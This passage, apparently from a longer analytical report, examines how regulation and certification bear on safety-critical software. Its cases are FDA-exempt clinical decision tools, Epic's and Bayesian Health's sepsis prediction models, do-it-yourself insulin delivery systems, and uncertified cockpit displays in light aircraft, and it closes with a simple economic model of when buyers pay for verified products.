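- *Premarket approval* is for high-risk devices, such as implanted defibrillators. The maker has to supply scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

None of these routes requires a proof that the software meets a specification. The FDA relies on tests and trials, as it does for medicines, some of which work by mechanisms nobody understands. Most decision-support tools that count as devices are in the moderate-risk class, so their makers need only show equivalence, as MedCity News (2021) explains.

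### Software that needs no clearance

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a lab result or a treatment guideline.
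- It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Under the last condition, software does not need certification if doctors can read the reasoning behind its recommendations. That is reasonable when a doctor has an afternoon to compare treatments for kidney disease. The FDA does not accept this for urgent decisions, because people in a hurry tend to follow the software's suggestion, or to do nothing if it makes none. Drivers who supervise a Level 2 car have a similar problem. The exemption also covers only software for professionals, so a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients to use themselves is still regulated as a medical device, although some patients build their own.

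FDA loosened its guidance on clinical software in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A company can therefore sell doctors a program that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without FDA review. If the program predicted a heart attack within the next 24 hours, FDA would still regulate it.

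In the legal commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that FDA has not said where the line falls between those two cases. They also note that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment and can withdraw its leniency at any time. They welcome some of the loosening but question whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can harm patients.

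The new leniency does not apply to sepsis alerts. The examples of devices in FDA's guidance include software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and alerts staff. Hundreds of hospitals were already using such software without clearance.

### How many hospitals check their models

If no regulator has reviewed a model, the hospital's own checks may be the only independent ones. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, of 2,425 hospitals' responses to a 2023 survey. About 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had checked for bias, meaning whether a model works less well for some groups of patients.

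Federal figures for the following year, 2024, look much better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive models, and that 82 percent of those hospitals had checked their models for accuracy and 74 percent for bias.

Most of the difference seems to come from how the two teams counted. Both used the American Hospital Association's survey, which let hospitals say they had checked all or most of their models, or only some or a few. The federal headline figures include both answers, while Nong's figures are close to the share that had checked all or most.

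| Hospitals that checked their models for | Nong, 2023 | Federal, 2023: all or most models | Federal, 2023: any models | Federal, 2024: all or most models | Federal, 2024: any models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |

The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent between the two years. Comparing Nong's 44 percent with the federal 74 percent would make the improvement look more than twice as large.

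All of these figures may be too high. Nong's team warned that hospitals may overstate how much they evaluate their models, according to MedTech Dive. In 2024, 15 percent of hospitals using models did not know whether anyone had checked the models for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. Neither analysis shows how thorough the checks were or how often hospitals dropped models that performed poorly.

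In Nong's analysis of the survey, 79 percent of hospitals with predictive models had some from the company that supplied their electronic records system, 59 percent used models from other companies, and a little over half had built some themselves. Hospitals that built their own were more likely to check them. Nong says that hospitals with less money tend to buy models off the shelf, which may be suited to patients very different from their own.

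Chang and colleagues found that 90 percent of hospitals using the market-leading records system had predictive models, compared with 50 percent of hospitals using other systems. Part of this gap may reflect size and money, since 96 percent of large hospitals used such models and only 59 percent of small ones. Convenience probably matters too. A model from the records vendor already has access to the data and can show alerts on screens staff use all day, whereas a rival product needs a new contract and a new connection to the records.

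### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, one of the largest suppliers of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect model.

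In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. The model's AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, according to 2 Minute Medicine. At the researchers' alert threshold, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of stays.

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model by then. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the researchers attributed this to easy integration with the records system and loose federal regulation. A hospital comparing the model with a certified but less accurate tool would have relied on Epic's own figures.

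Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why Epic's tool performed worse in testing than claimed. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work, so the model learned to predict what doctors were about to do.

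Timing can make such a model look much better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score rises at a quarter past two. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at four, a test that compares the score with the definition will count this as a warning nearly two hours early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

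Michigan researchers looked for this effect in a later study of 77,000 hospitalised adults. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model looked accurate mainly on predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside tests. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. These include some of the hospitals that most needed accurate predictions.

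Epic objected that the 2021 test was run without the analysis and tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. That may be fair, but a hospital has to check the model on its own patients to find out that it needs tuning.

Epic's other reply deserves more weight because it cites an independent randomised trial that measured patient outcomes (Epic, 2021). The trial was small, with about 600 emergency patients at a single hospital. Epic's warning system sent alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, and it led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. This suggests that a mediocre predictor can still be useful if the right people respond to it quickly.

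### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The old model ran in the background for comparison. The new model was better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

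To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the test.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

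The required thresholds vary so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time (last row of the table). These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of Michigan's cases instead of 60 percent. Many of them probably arrived already very ill, and no software could have given much warning, but a hospital should know that the model does not help with these patients.

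The new model relies less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. False alarms were still common. At the same thresholds, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one that came in the four hours before sepsis. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model locally and to silence repeated alerts.

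By August 2025, according to Epic's figures, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. FDA had cleared neither. The organisations still using the old model were probably not choosing assurance over performance, because they had kept the worse of two uncleared models from the same supplier three years after the better one came out. Switching to a new model and tuning it takes staff time that keeping the old one does not.

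### The evidence for the Johns Hopkins system

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, which the company Bayesian Health sells. They tested it in a prospective study, following patients while hospitals were using the system. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* says that the study, published in 2022, covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18 percent less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Bayesian Health says the system caught 82 percent of sepsis cases.

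As Healthcare Dive explains, the 18 percent reduction in mortality applies to sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The researchers compared them with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. The system had flagged everyone in both groups, so the study did not compare patients with and without it, and doesn't show that installing it reduces a hospital's sepsis deaths by 18 percent.

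Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may have done better for other reasons. A nurse on a quiet, well-staffed ward is more likely to confirm an alert quickly, but also to start treatment quickly without one. Patients with typical symptoms may be both easier to confirm and easier to treat. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, the comparison could instead understate any benefit of prompt confirmation. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, such as how ill the patients were, but only a trial that assigned some patients or hospitals to go without the alerts could account for the rest.

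Later reports from customers have the same weakness. An executive at MemorialCare, a California hospital group, told MedCity News (*How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*, 2026) that mortality was 3.6 percentage points lower when staff engaged with the system's flags. The executive also said the system was more than twice as sensitive as the group's previous tool. That comparison is more useful to a buyer, although it comes from a satisfied customer.

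### What FDA cleared

Bayesian applied for clearance of its continuous sepsis monitoring system in March 2025, and FDA granted it on 30 April 2026, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). It was the first system of this kind to be cleared.

The summary that FDA (2026) published with its decision describes a test on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. A computer first screened out the visits that clearly did not involve sepsis, and physicians judged the others. The system got credit for a sepsis case if it raised a flag within 24 hours before or after onset.

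| | Visits with sepsis | Visits without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 784 |
| Not flagged, or flagged outside the 24 hours | 48 | 6,715 |

The system detected 79.4 percent of the 233 sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert in 89.5 percent of the other visits. The criterion set before the test required the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to exceed 80 percent for both figures. The rate of correct non-alerts met this easily, but the detection rate did not, with an interval from 74.2 to 84.6 percent. The system would have had to detect about 198 of the cases to pass.

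FDA cleared the system anyway, based on its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags. Of the 1,895 flags in the test, 11.7 percent were correct. Only about 3 percent of the visits involved sepsis, and when a condition is that rare, even a fairly accurate system raises many false alarms. FDA's decision may have been sensible, but a buyer can't infer from the clearance that the system passed every test set for it.

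The predicate was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which had come through the De Novo route. Its main performance goal was an AUC of at least 0.75, according to Innolitics. It uses up to 22 inputs to make a single prediction for a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Bayesian's system uses 115 inputs and monitors adult patients whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. FDA accepted that these differences raised no new questions about safety or effectiveness. Because the two products are for such different groups of patients, FDA judged them equivalent without measuring this in a direct comparison.

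In its summary, Bayesian also reports "verification", by which it means code reviews and tests. The company altered the inputs to simulate measurement errors and missing data, and checked how much the results changed. These tests check experimentally for the kind of local robustness that researchers prove for image networks, but they cover only the changes the company tried.

Clearance still gives a hospital things that Epic's information sheet did not. Doubtful cases were labeled as sepsis or not by physicians rather than from billing codes. The summary lists groups for whom the company has not validated the system, including children, maternity patients and people who have had surgery in the past 90 minutes. Bayesian also has a plan to monitor the system's accuracy after sale. The FDA did not approve any future changes in advance, so a significant update may need another application.

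The clearance doesn't show whether Bayesian's system is better than Epic's second model. Bayesian's test counted some flags raised after sepsis had begun as correct, while Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before it began. The two tests also defined sepsis differently and used different patients. A hospital could compare the two systems better by running one silently beside the other, as Wong and colleagues did with Epic's two versions.

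### Why hospitals don't simply pick the most accurate tool

Hospitals were using Bayesian's system before FDA cleared it. Cleveland Clinic (2025) had it in thirteen hospitals seven months before the clearance and was already planning to expand. These hospitals therefore can't have chosen the system because it was cleared, though the published study may have influenced them.

Suchi Saria, who founded Bayesian, told MedCity News that clearance is "only the floor", because a tool affects patients only if it changes what clinicians do. Saria has a commercial interest in this argument, since Bayesian's selling points go beyond clearance, but experience with Epic's first model supports it. STAT reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals switched them off. For the same reason, the designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system had made it a priority not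 to annoy pilots.

Suppose one tool catches 80 percent of sepsis cases, but staff act on only 30 percent of its correct alerts. Another catches 60 percent, and staff act on 60 percent of its correct alerts. The first leads to action in 24 percent of cases and the second in 36 percent, so the tool that catches fewer cases does more good. Staff may read more of a tool's alerts if it fits into the existing records system, which is a legitimate reason to prefer it.

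Before MemorialCare switched the system on, its staff and Bayesian's agreed on what nurses and doctors would do after an alert. MemorialCare says 90 percent of clinicians in its emergency department now use the system. Small hospitals may not be able to afford that much preparation. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, Saria also names money as one of the factors that determine whether such tools reach patients.

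Certification can make a system more affordable for hospitals. In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had approved an add-on payment for its device. The company had said that FDA clearance put it in a good position to get one. A hospital may therefore choose the certified system because Medicare helps pay for it, regardless of what the hospital thinks of the evidence behind the certificate.

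### Clinicians and general chatbots

Clinicians can bypass the hospital's choice by asking a chatbot. In a 2025 survey of doctors and nurses in many countries by the publisher Elsevier, 48 percent said they had used an AI tool for work, up from 26 percent a year earlier. Most of those users had tried a general tool such as ChatGPT. Device regulation depends on what the maker intends a product for, so it ordinarily doesn't cover general chatbots, which their makers don't sell for diagnosing patients.

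The alternative is a specialised assistant such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions with citations to medical research, or UpToDate Expert AI, which draws on a reference work that physicians write and edit. Doctors can look up the source of an answer, which gives them some assurance but does not prove that the answer is right.

Vishwanath and colleagues compared two clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI) with three general models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025). The 1,000 test items were medical exam questions and health conversations, and the researchers scored the conversations against criteria written by physicians. The general models did better than the clinical tools, and GPT-5 did best.

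The result is a good reason to doubt that a medical label means better answers, but it is weaker evidence about which tool a doctor should use. The exam questions had been public for years, so the general models may have been trained on them, and OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, created the set of conversations. The tests involved no patients, and Epic's first sepsis model also scored well on paper. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its staff would need to know how often doctors notice a wrong answer, which exam questions can't measure.

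## People who choose uncertified equipment for themselves

Some people with diabetes and some private pilots have used equipment that no regulator had approved, because they thought it worked better or because the approved kind cost far more. They risked their own lives, whereas a doctor who relies on an uncertified chatbot risks somebody else's health.

### The insulin loop

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over the years, and too much can make a person pass out within hours. The right dose changes with meals, exercise and sleep.

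In an *automated insulin delivery* system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump delivers more or less insulin in response. The cycle repeats every 5 to 10 minutes, according to *Closed-loop systems*, a review by Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton (2024).

Suppose a user's glucose is 200 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and one unit from an earlier dose hasn't acted yet. A simple algorithm would predict 150. If the target is 110, the user needs another 0.8 units, and the algorithm might deliver part of that and check again five minutes later. If it predicted 60, it would stop the pump. It can't remove insulin already delivered, and insulin under the skin acts slowly, so users of current commercial systems still have to enter their meals.

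Patients with diabetes released their own automated insulin delivery system, OpenAPS, in 2015, a year before the first commercial one, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, won approval. They had started by reverse-engineering glucose sensors so that they could see the readings online, and they shared the code under the slogan "We are not waiting". Two other systems, AndroidAPS and Loop, followed. Users buy an ordinary pump and sensor and install the free software that connects them, so the uncertified part is mainly the algorithm that decides the insulin dose.

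In *Examining the Emotional and Physical Health Impact*, Cleal, Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 10,000 users worldwide. They analysed accounts from 383 users in 29 countries, who often mentioned better sleep and less fear of low glucose at night. One had struggled to persuade a worried wife about plans to "turn over control of my diabetes to open source code". The researchers recruited current users through online groups, so the sample leaves out people who had tried such a system and given up.

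### What the comparisons found

For some time the 670G was the only commercial system in Austria. *Retrospective Comparison of Commercially Available Automated Insulin Delivery* (Schütz, Rami-Merhar and colleagues, 2024) compared 116 people who used it with 28 who used open-source systems, over three to six months each. The table shows the median share of time at each glucose level.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Open-source | MiniMed 670G |
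|---|---|---|
| Above 250 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 181–250 | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| 70–180 (target range) | 81.7% | 73.9% |
| 54–69 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Below 54 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The difference in time spent in the target range is almost two hours a day, and the extra time just below the range is about seven minutes. But Schütz and colleagues ran no statistical tests, because the groups were so unequal in size, and the patients had not been assigned to a system at random. People who can build their own system may be better educated and more involved in their care, and might have done well with either system.

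The safety data are limited too. Two 670G users had a severe low that required someone else's help, one of them while the sensor had failed and the automation was off. None of the 28 open-source users had one, but at the 670G users' rate, a group that size would be expected to have only about half an episode in total, so the absence of episodes is weak evidence that the open-source systems were safer.

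Part of the gap probably came from the 670G's design. Its automatic mode aimed for a standard 120 mg/dL and required calibration two to four times a day. In one study, a third of users had stopped using that mode after a year. Open-source users could choose their own target and didn't have to calibrate. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* lists a British study with a similar gap, in which 30 open-source users spent 78.5 percent of their time in range and 38 users of the 670G spent 68.2 percent.

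The CREATE trial dealt with self-selection by randomly assigning 97 adults and children to use either a version of AndroidAPS or a pump and sensor without the automation. ACP Diabetes Monthly's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) reports that over 24 weeks, average time in range rose from 61.2 to 71.2 percent with AndroidAPS and fell from 57.7 to 54.5 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours 21 minutes a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 19 points.

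This is much better evidence than the Austrian comparison, but it establishes only that an open-source loop beats no loop, not that it beats a certified one. The patients also had help that most self-builders lack. Diabettech's *Commercial AID or Open Source?*, an essay from within the open-source community, points out that trial staff reviewed the patients' data at scheduled visits and advised them on settings.

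Nobody in either group had a severe low or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. But only about half of the 97 patients used the loop, for 24 weeks each, which is roughly 22 patient-years. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe lows could still be as high as one for every seven or eight patients each year.

A smaller trial gave 20 adults four weeks on AndroidAPS and four on an ordinary pump without a continuous sensor. Their glucose was in range 76.6 percent of the time with AndroidAPS and 58.0 percent with the ordinary pump, according to Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*. They note that the results of both trials resemble those from trials of commercial systems.

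### How commercial systems caught up

The certified systems have improved since the 670G. In a randomised trial listed by Kadiyala and colleagues, Medtronic's next model, the 780G, kept adolescents and young adults in range 67 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the 670G. In everyday use, the 670G's automation ran 63 to 90 percent of the time, while that of several newer commercial systems and the open-source ones ran 90 to 99 percent of the time.

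The most recent comparison found no lasting difference. In *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026) followed 198 Canadians aged 19 or under, of whom 143 used open-source systems and 55 used a commercial one from Tandem. After six months, both groups' glucose was in range 64 to 65 percent of the time. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.4 points in Tandem's favour to 3.7 in favour of open source, so an advantage as large as the 7.8 points in Austria is unlikely for these patients.

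That study was not randomised either, and by 18 months only 63 of the 198 still had time-in-range data. A Vancouver clinic had built and supported the open-source systems, so these families were not typical do-it-yourself users. Kadiyala and colleagues found no randomised trials that directly compared rival systems. On present evidence, a new patient has little reason to expect better glucose control from an open-source system than from a current commercial one, though the open-source system may offer more choice of settings and devices. According to Diabettech, some parents of older children have moved to commercial systems because those systems need less constant attention.

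### How Loop won clearance

In 2019 the FDA began clearing dosing algorithms as separate products, in a moderate-risk class for software that works with other makers' devices. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* identifies Tandem's algorithm as the first. An open-source algorithm could now be submitted for clearance without its own pump, but an organisation had to take responsibility for it.

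Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software, took on the Loop algorithm with evidence from people who were already using it without approval. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (2021), Lum, Bailey and colleagues, including Tidepool staff, followed 558 adults and children for six months after they started using Loop. Their average time in range rose from 67 to 73 percent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from the attention people give to a new device.

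In January 2023, Tidepool Loop became the first open-source project of its kind to receive FDA clearance. The clearance covers Tidepool's version, not the ones patients build and modify at home. Tidepool Loop was not yet on sale when Kadiyala and colleagues published their review in October 2024, so patients who wanted the algorithm before then had to use uncertified versions.

Doctors were slower than patients to accept these systems. Wilkinson and de Bock cite a survey in which only 9 percent of diabetes professionals would raise the subject of open-source systems with a patient, but 47 percent would consider using one if they had type 1 diabetes themselves. The difference suggests that many worried more about who would be responsible if a system failed than about whether it worked. American and European diabetes associations now recommend that clinicians support patients who choose these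 systems, according to Hejla and colleagues.

### Cheap displays for light aircraft

American pilots who build their own aircraft register them as "experimental" and can fit instruments that the FAA has not approved. For decades, the owner of a factory-built Cessna was not allowed to fit such instruments. The restriction mattered most for the attitude indicator, which shows a pilot in cloud whether the wings are level and whether the nose is up or down. The traditional kind contains a gyroscope driven by a vacuum pump and fails often enough that pilots practise flying without it.

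Garmin's G5, a small digital flight instrument with a backup battery, cost less than $2,000 for an experimental aircraft, while equivalent certified equipment cost tens of thousands, according to *Cheaper, safer, better*, by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Much of the difference was the cost of checking software under DO-178, a standard that also applies to airliners. A Garmin manager told AOPA that a product costing a couple of million dollars to develop under simpler industry standards might cost $8 to $10 million to certify for aircraft under 6,000 pounds, and $20 million for the whole small-aircraft market. The manager said the extra money would not perceptibly change how the unit performed.

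Larger displays had a similar price gap. AOPA's *Technique* puts the price of Dynon's integrated SkyView system at about $10,000, less than half that of comparable certified equipment. Dynon's products were in 15,000 of the country's roughly 35,000 experimental and light-sport aircraft. But AOPA's *Avionics* says that makers of uncertified instruments did not individually test some components that must be tested that way in certified ones, and that some displays became unreliable without GPS.

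### How the FAA made room

The FAA first let owners of certified aircraft add uncertified angle-of-attack indicators, which help warn of a stall, as long as the indicators didn't replace any equipment. In March 2016 it extended this permission to other equipment, such as terrain warnings, fire detectors and extra attitude indicators. The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) sets out the conditions.

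The reviewer assumes that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is, and considers what would happen. If the consequences are minor, the maker can propose an industry standard and certify its own compliance, and the FAA normally doesn't inspect the factory first. The approved instruments must stay in place, and the new one may need a label saying it is not for primary use. Nobody has to establish how often the new equipment fails, which is the expensive part of the evidence for software.

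The policy resembles runtime assurance, with the old certified instruments as the backup and the pilot as the switch. But the pilot may not follow the label. Dave Hirschman, who wrote the *Technique* article, describes a practice approach on which an ageing certified navigator pointed about 20 degrees off course while an uncertified portable one tracked it accurately. He admits he prefers the uncertified equipment when the two disagree. That may be the better choice, but it means the newer device's failures can matter more than the FAA's reviewers assumed.

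In April 2016 the FAA went further and approved a Dynon display as a *replacement* for the main attitude indicator in a certified Cessna. Garmin soon sold a certified G5 for a little over $2,000. For simple devices like the G5, the FAA had agreed to test the finished unit against a specification instead of examining its code line by line. AOPA attributes this shift to new attitudes and interpretations at the agency, since no regulation had changed.

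In August 2017 the FAA replaced many detailed design requirements for small aeroplanes with statements of the safety they must achieve. It then accepted 35 industry standards as ways to comply, according to its *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* (2022). In July 2025 the agency published its MOSAIC rule, which lets much larger and faster aircraft into the light-sport category. Manufacturers in that category declare that their aircraft meet industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. The part of the rule on certifying such aircraft took effect in July 2026.

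### Better displays without fewer deaths

Everyone in this debate expected digital displays to make flying safer. In 2010 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested that by comparing light aircraft of the same models, built between 2002 and 2006, with digital displays ("glass cockpits") or with conventional dials. The counts below come from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* (2010), and the rates from Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*

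| | Glass cockpit | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The overall accident rates were almost equal, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with the better displays. The study tested the assumption behind the push to make uncertified displays available, that pilots with more information have fewer fatal accidents. It doesn't show that uncertified displays are dangerous, because all the displays it covered were certified and factory-fitted.

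The two groups were used for different kinds of flying. Trescott reports average trips of 96 miles for the glass-cockpit aircraft and 25 miles for the others, which did more of the training flights. A student who bounces a landing at low speed is much more likely to survive than a pilot who hits a hill in cloud.

A difference like this can hide a benefit. Suppose aircraft with conventional dials have 0.4 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours on local flights and 1.6 on long trips, and digital displays cut both rates by a quarter, to 0.3 and 1.2. If the conventional aircraft spend 90 percent of their hours on local flights, their overall rate is 0.52. If the digital ones spend 80 percent of theirs on long trips, their overall rate is 1.02, even though they are safer on both kinds of flight.

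Differences in use probably explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that the NTSB also found a higher fatal accident rate for glass-cockpit aircraft on personal and business flights alone, and in both good and bad weather. Their pilots were also more experienced. These comparisons rest on few accidents, and on flight hours from a survey that only a quarter to a third of the owners answered. Plane & Pilot objects that the glass-cockpit aircraft did better on personal and business flights than general aviation as a whole, but the general aviation average includes many much older aircraft.

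The display may also change which flights people make. A pilot who can see weather and terrain on a screen may set out on a day when a pilot with dials would have stayed home. If so, adjusting for the longer trips would remove part of the display's effect. A board member asked whether the aircraft or the mission explained the results, and a staff member couldn't say for sure.

Digital displays also fail in unfamiliar ways. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) describes a 2007 flight over New Mexico in which a blocked air-pressure tube knocked out the pilot's airspeed, altitude and climb readings at once. With conventional dials, the pilot would have lost only the airspeed reading. The screen showed that a computer had failed, but not why, or whether the pilot could fix the problem in flight. Most of the NTSB's recommendations were therefore about training.

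A later study of more than 20,000 aircraft reached a similar conclusion. Its lead analyst told General Aviation News (2012) that the instrument panel mattered much less than the type of aircraft and how people flew it.

### Who can learn from their own experience

In both cases people began using the equipment first, evidence came later, and regulators then accommodated the practice, but the evidence was much better for insulin systems. A person with diabetes gets a new glucose reading every few minutes and can tell within weeks whether a system is working. Researchers can use the same readings to run a convincing trial with only 97 people.

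Aircraft owners can see that a display is clear and seldom breaks, but they can't tell from their own flying whether it makes them more likely to die. At the NTSB's fatal accident rate for glass cockpits, someone who flies 100 hours a year would have a fatal accident about once every thousand years. National statistics are of limited help, because GAO, the US Congress's audit office, considers the estimates of flight hours too weak to assess safety with confidence. Insulin users face a milder version of this problem with severe low blood sugar, since a good average glucose level doesn't rule out a rare software error that delivers too much insulin.

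The early insulin users were also unusually good at managing their diabetes. The people in Lum and colleagues' study started with an average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over about three months, of 6.8 percent. The American target is below 7 percent, and only 26 percent of patients in a large US registry met it in 2021–2022. The study's results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a hospital gave the same software to everyone. The CREATE trial is reassuring because it recruited patients from outside the open-source community, but those patients had support from trial staff.

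The argument that people may take risks with their own lives doesn't cover children, whose parents choose for them. In the Austrian study, open-source users under 13 spent 5.9 percent of their time below 70 mg/dL, about 85 minutes a day and more than any other age group. This group included only two children, so the result is a reason for further study, not evidence of harm. Certification also didn't cover seven of the 670G users, who were under 7, the minimum age for which regulators had approved it.

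Passengers are in a similar position. US rules require the pilot of an experimental aircraft to tell them that it is experimental, so they can at least decline to fly. A passenger in a certified Cessna can't easily tell which instruments went through full certification, or which one the pilot will trust if two disagree.

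## Competition and the demand for guarantees

Most buyers of technology choose risks that other people share, as the owner of a light aircraft does for a passenger. When the technology fails, some of the harm falls on those people. Whether a market rewards assurance depends largely on how much of that harm comes back to the buyer.

Suppose a verified product is worth 90 to its buyer and causes no harm. An unverified one at the same price is worth 100 but causes expected harm of 20, of which the buyer bears a share x. The buyer chooses the verified product only if

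90 > 100 − 20x, or x > ½

When everyone's harm is counted, the verified product is always better, with a value of 90 against 80. But a buyer who bears a fifth of the harm gets 96 from the unverified product, 6 more than from the verified one, while other people lose 16.

The threshold is the performance given up divided by the harm that verification prevents. If the proof misses some failures and the verified product still causes harm of 5, a buyer will choose it only if they bear more than two-thirds of the harm. If it causes harm of 10, no buyer has a reason to prefer it. If cheaper proofs narrowed the performance gap from 10 to 4, the threshold would fall, and a buyer who bore just over a fifth of the harm would choose the verified product.

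### Liability, insurance and harm to strangers

The law can change the buyer's choice without making the buyer liable. Suppose strangers suffer all the harm and recover 12 of the 20 from the maker, who adds 12 to the price. The unverified product is then worth 88 to the buyer, so the buyer prefers the verified one, which is worth 90. If the victims can't show what went wrong and recover only 4, the maker adds only 4, and the buyer prefers the unverified product, which is worth 96. A maker that accepts liability voluntarily, as with Level 3 cars, also has to recover the cost through the price.

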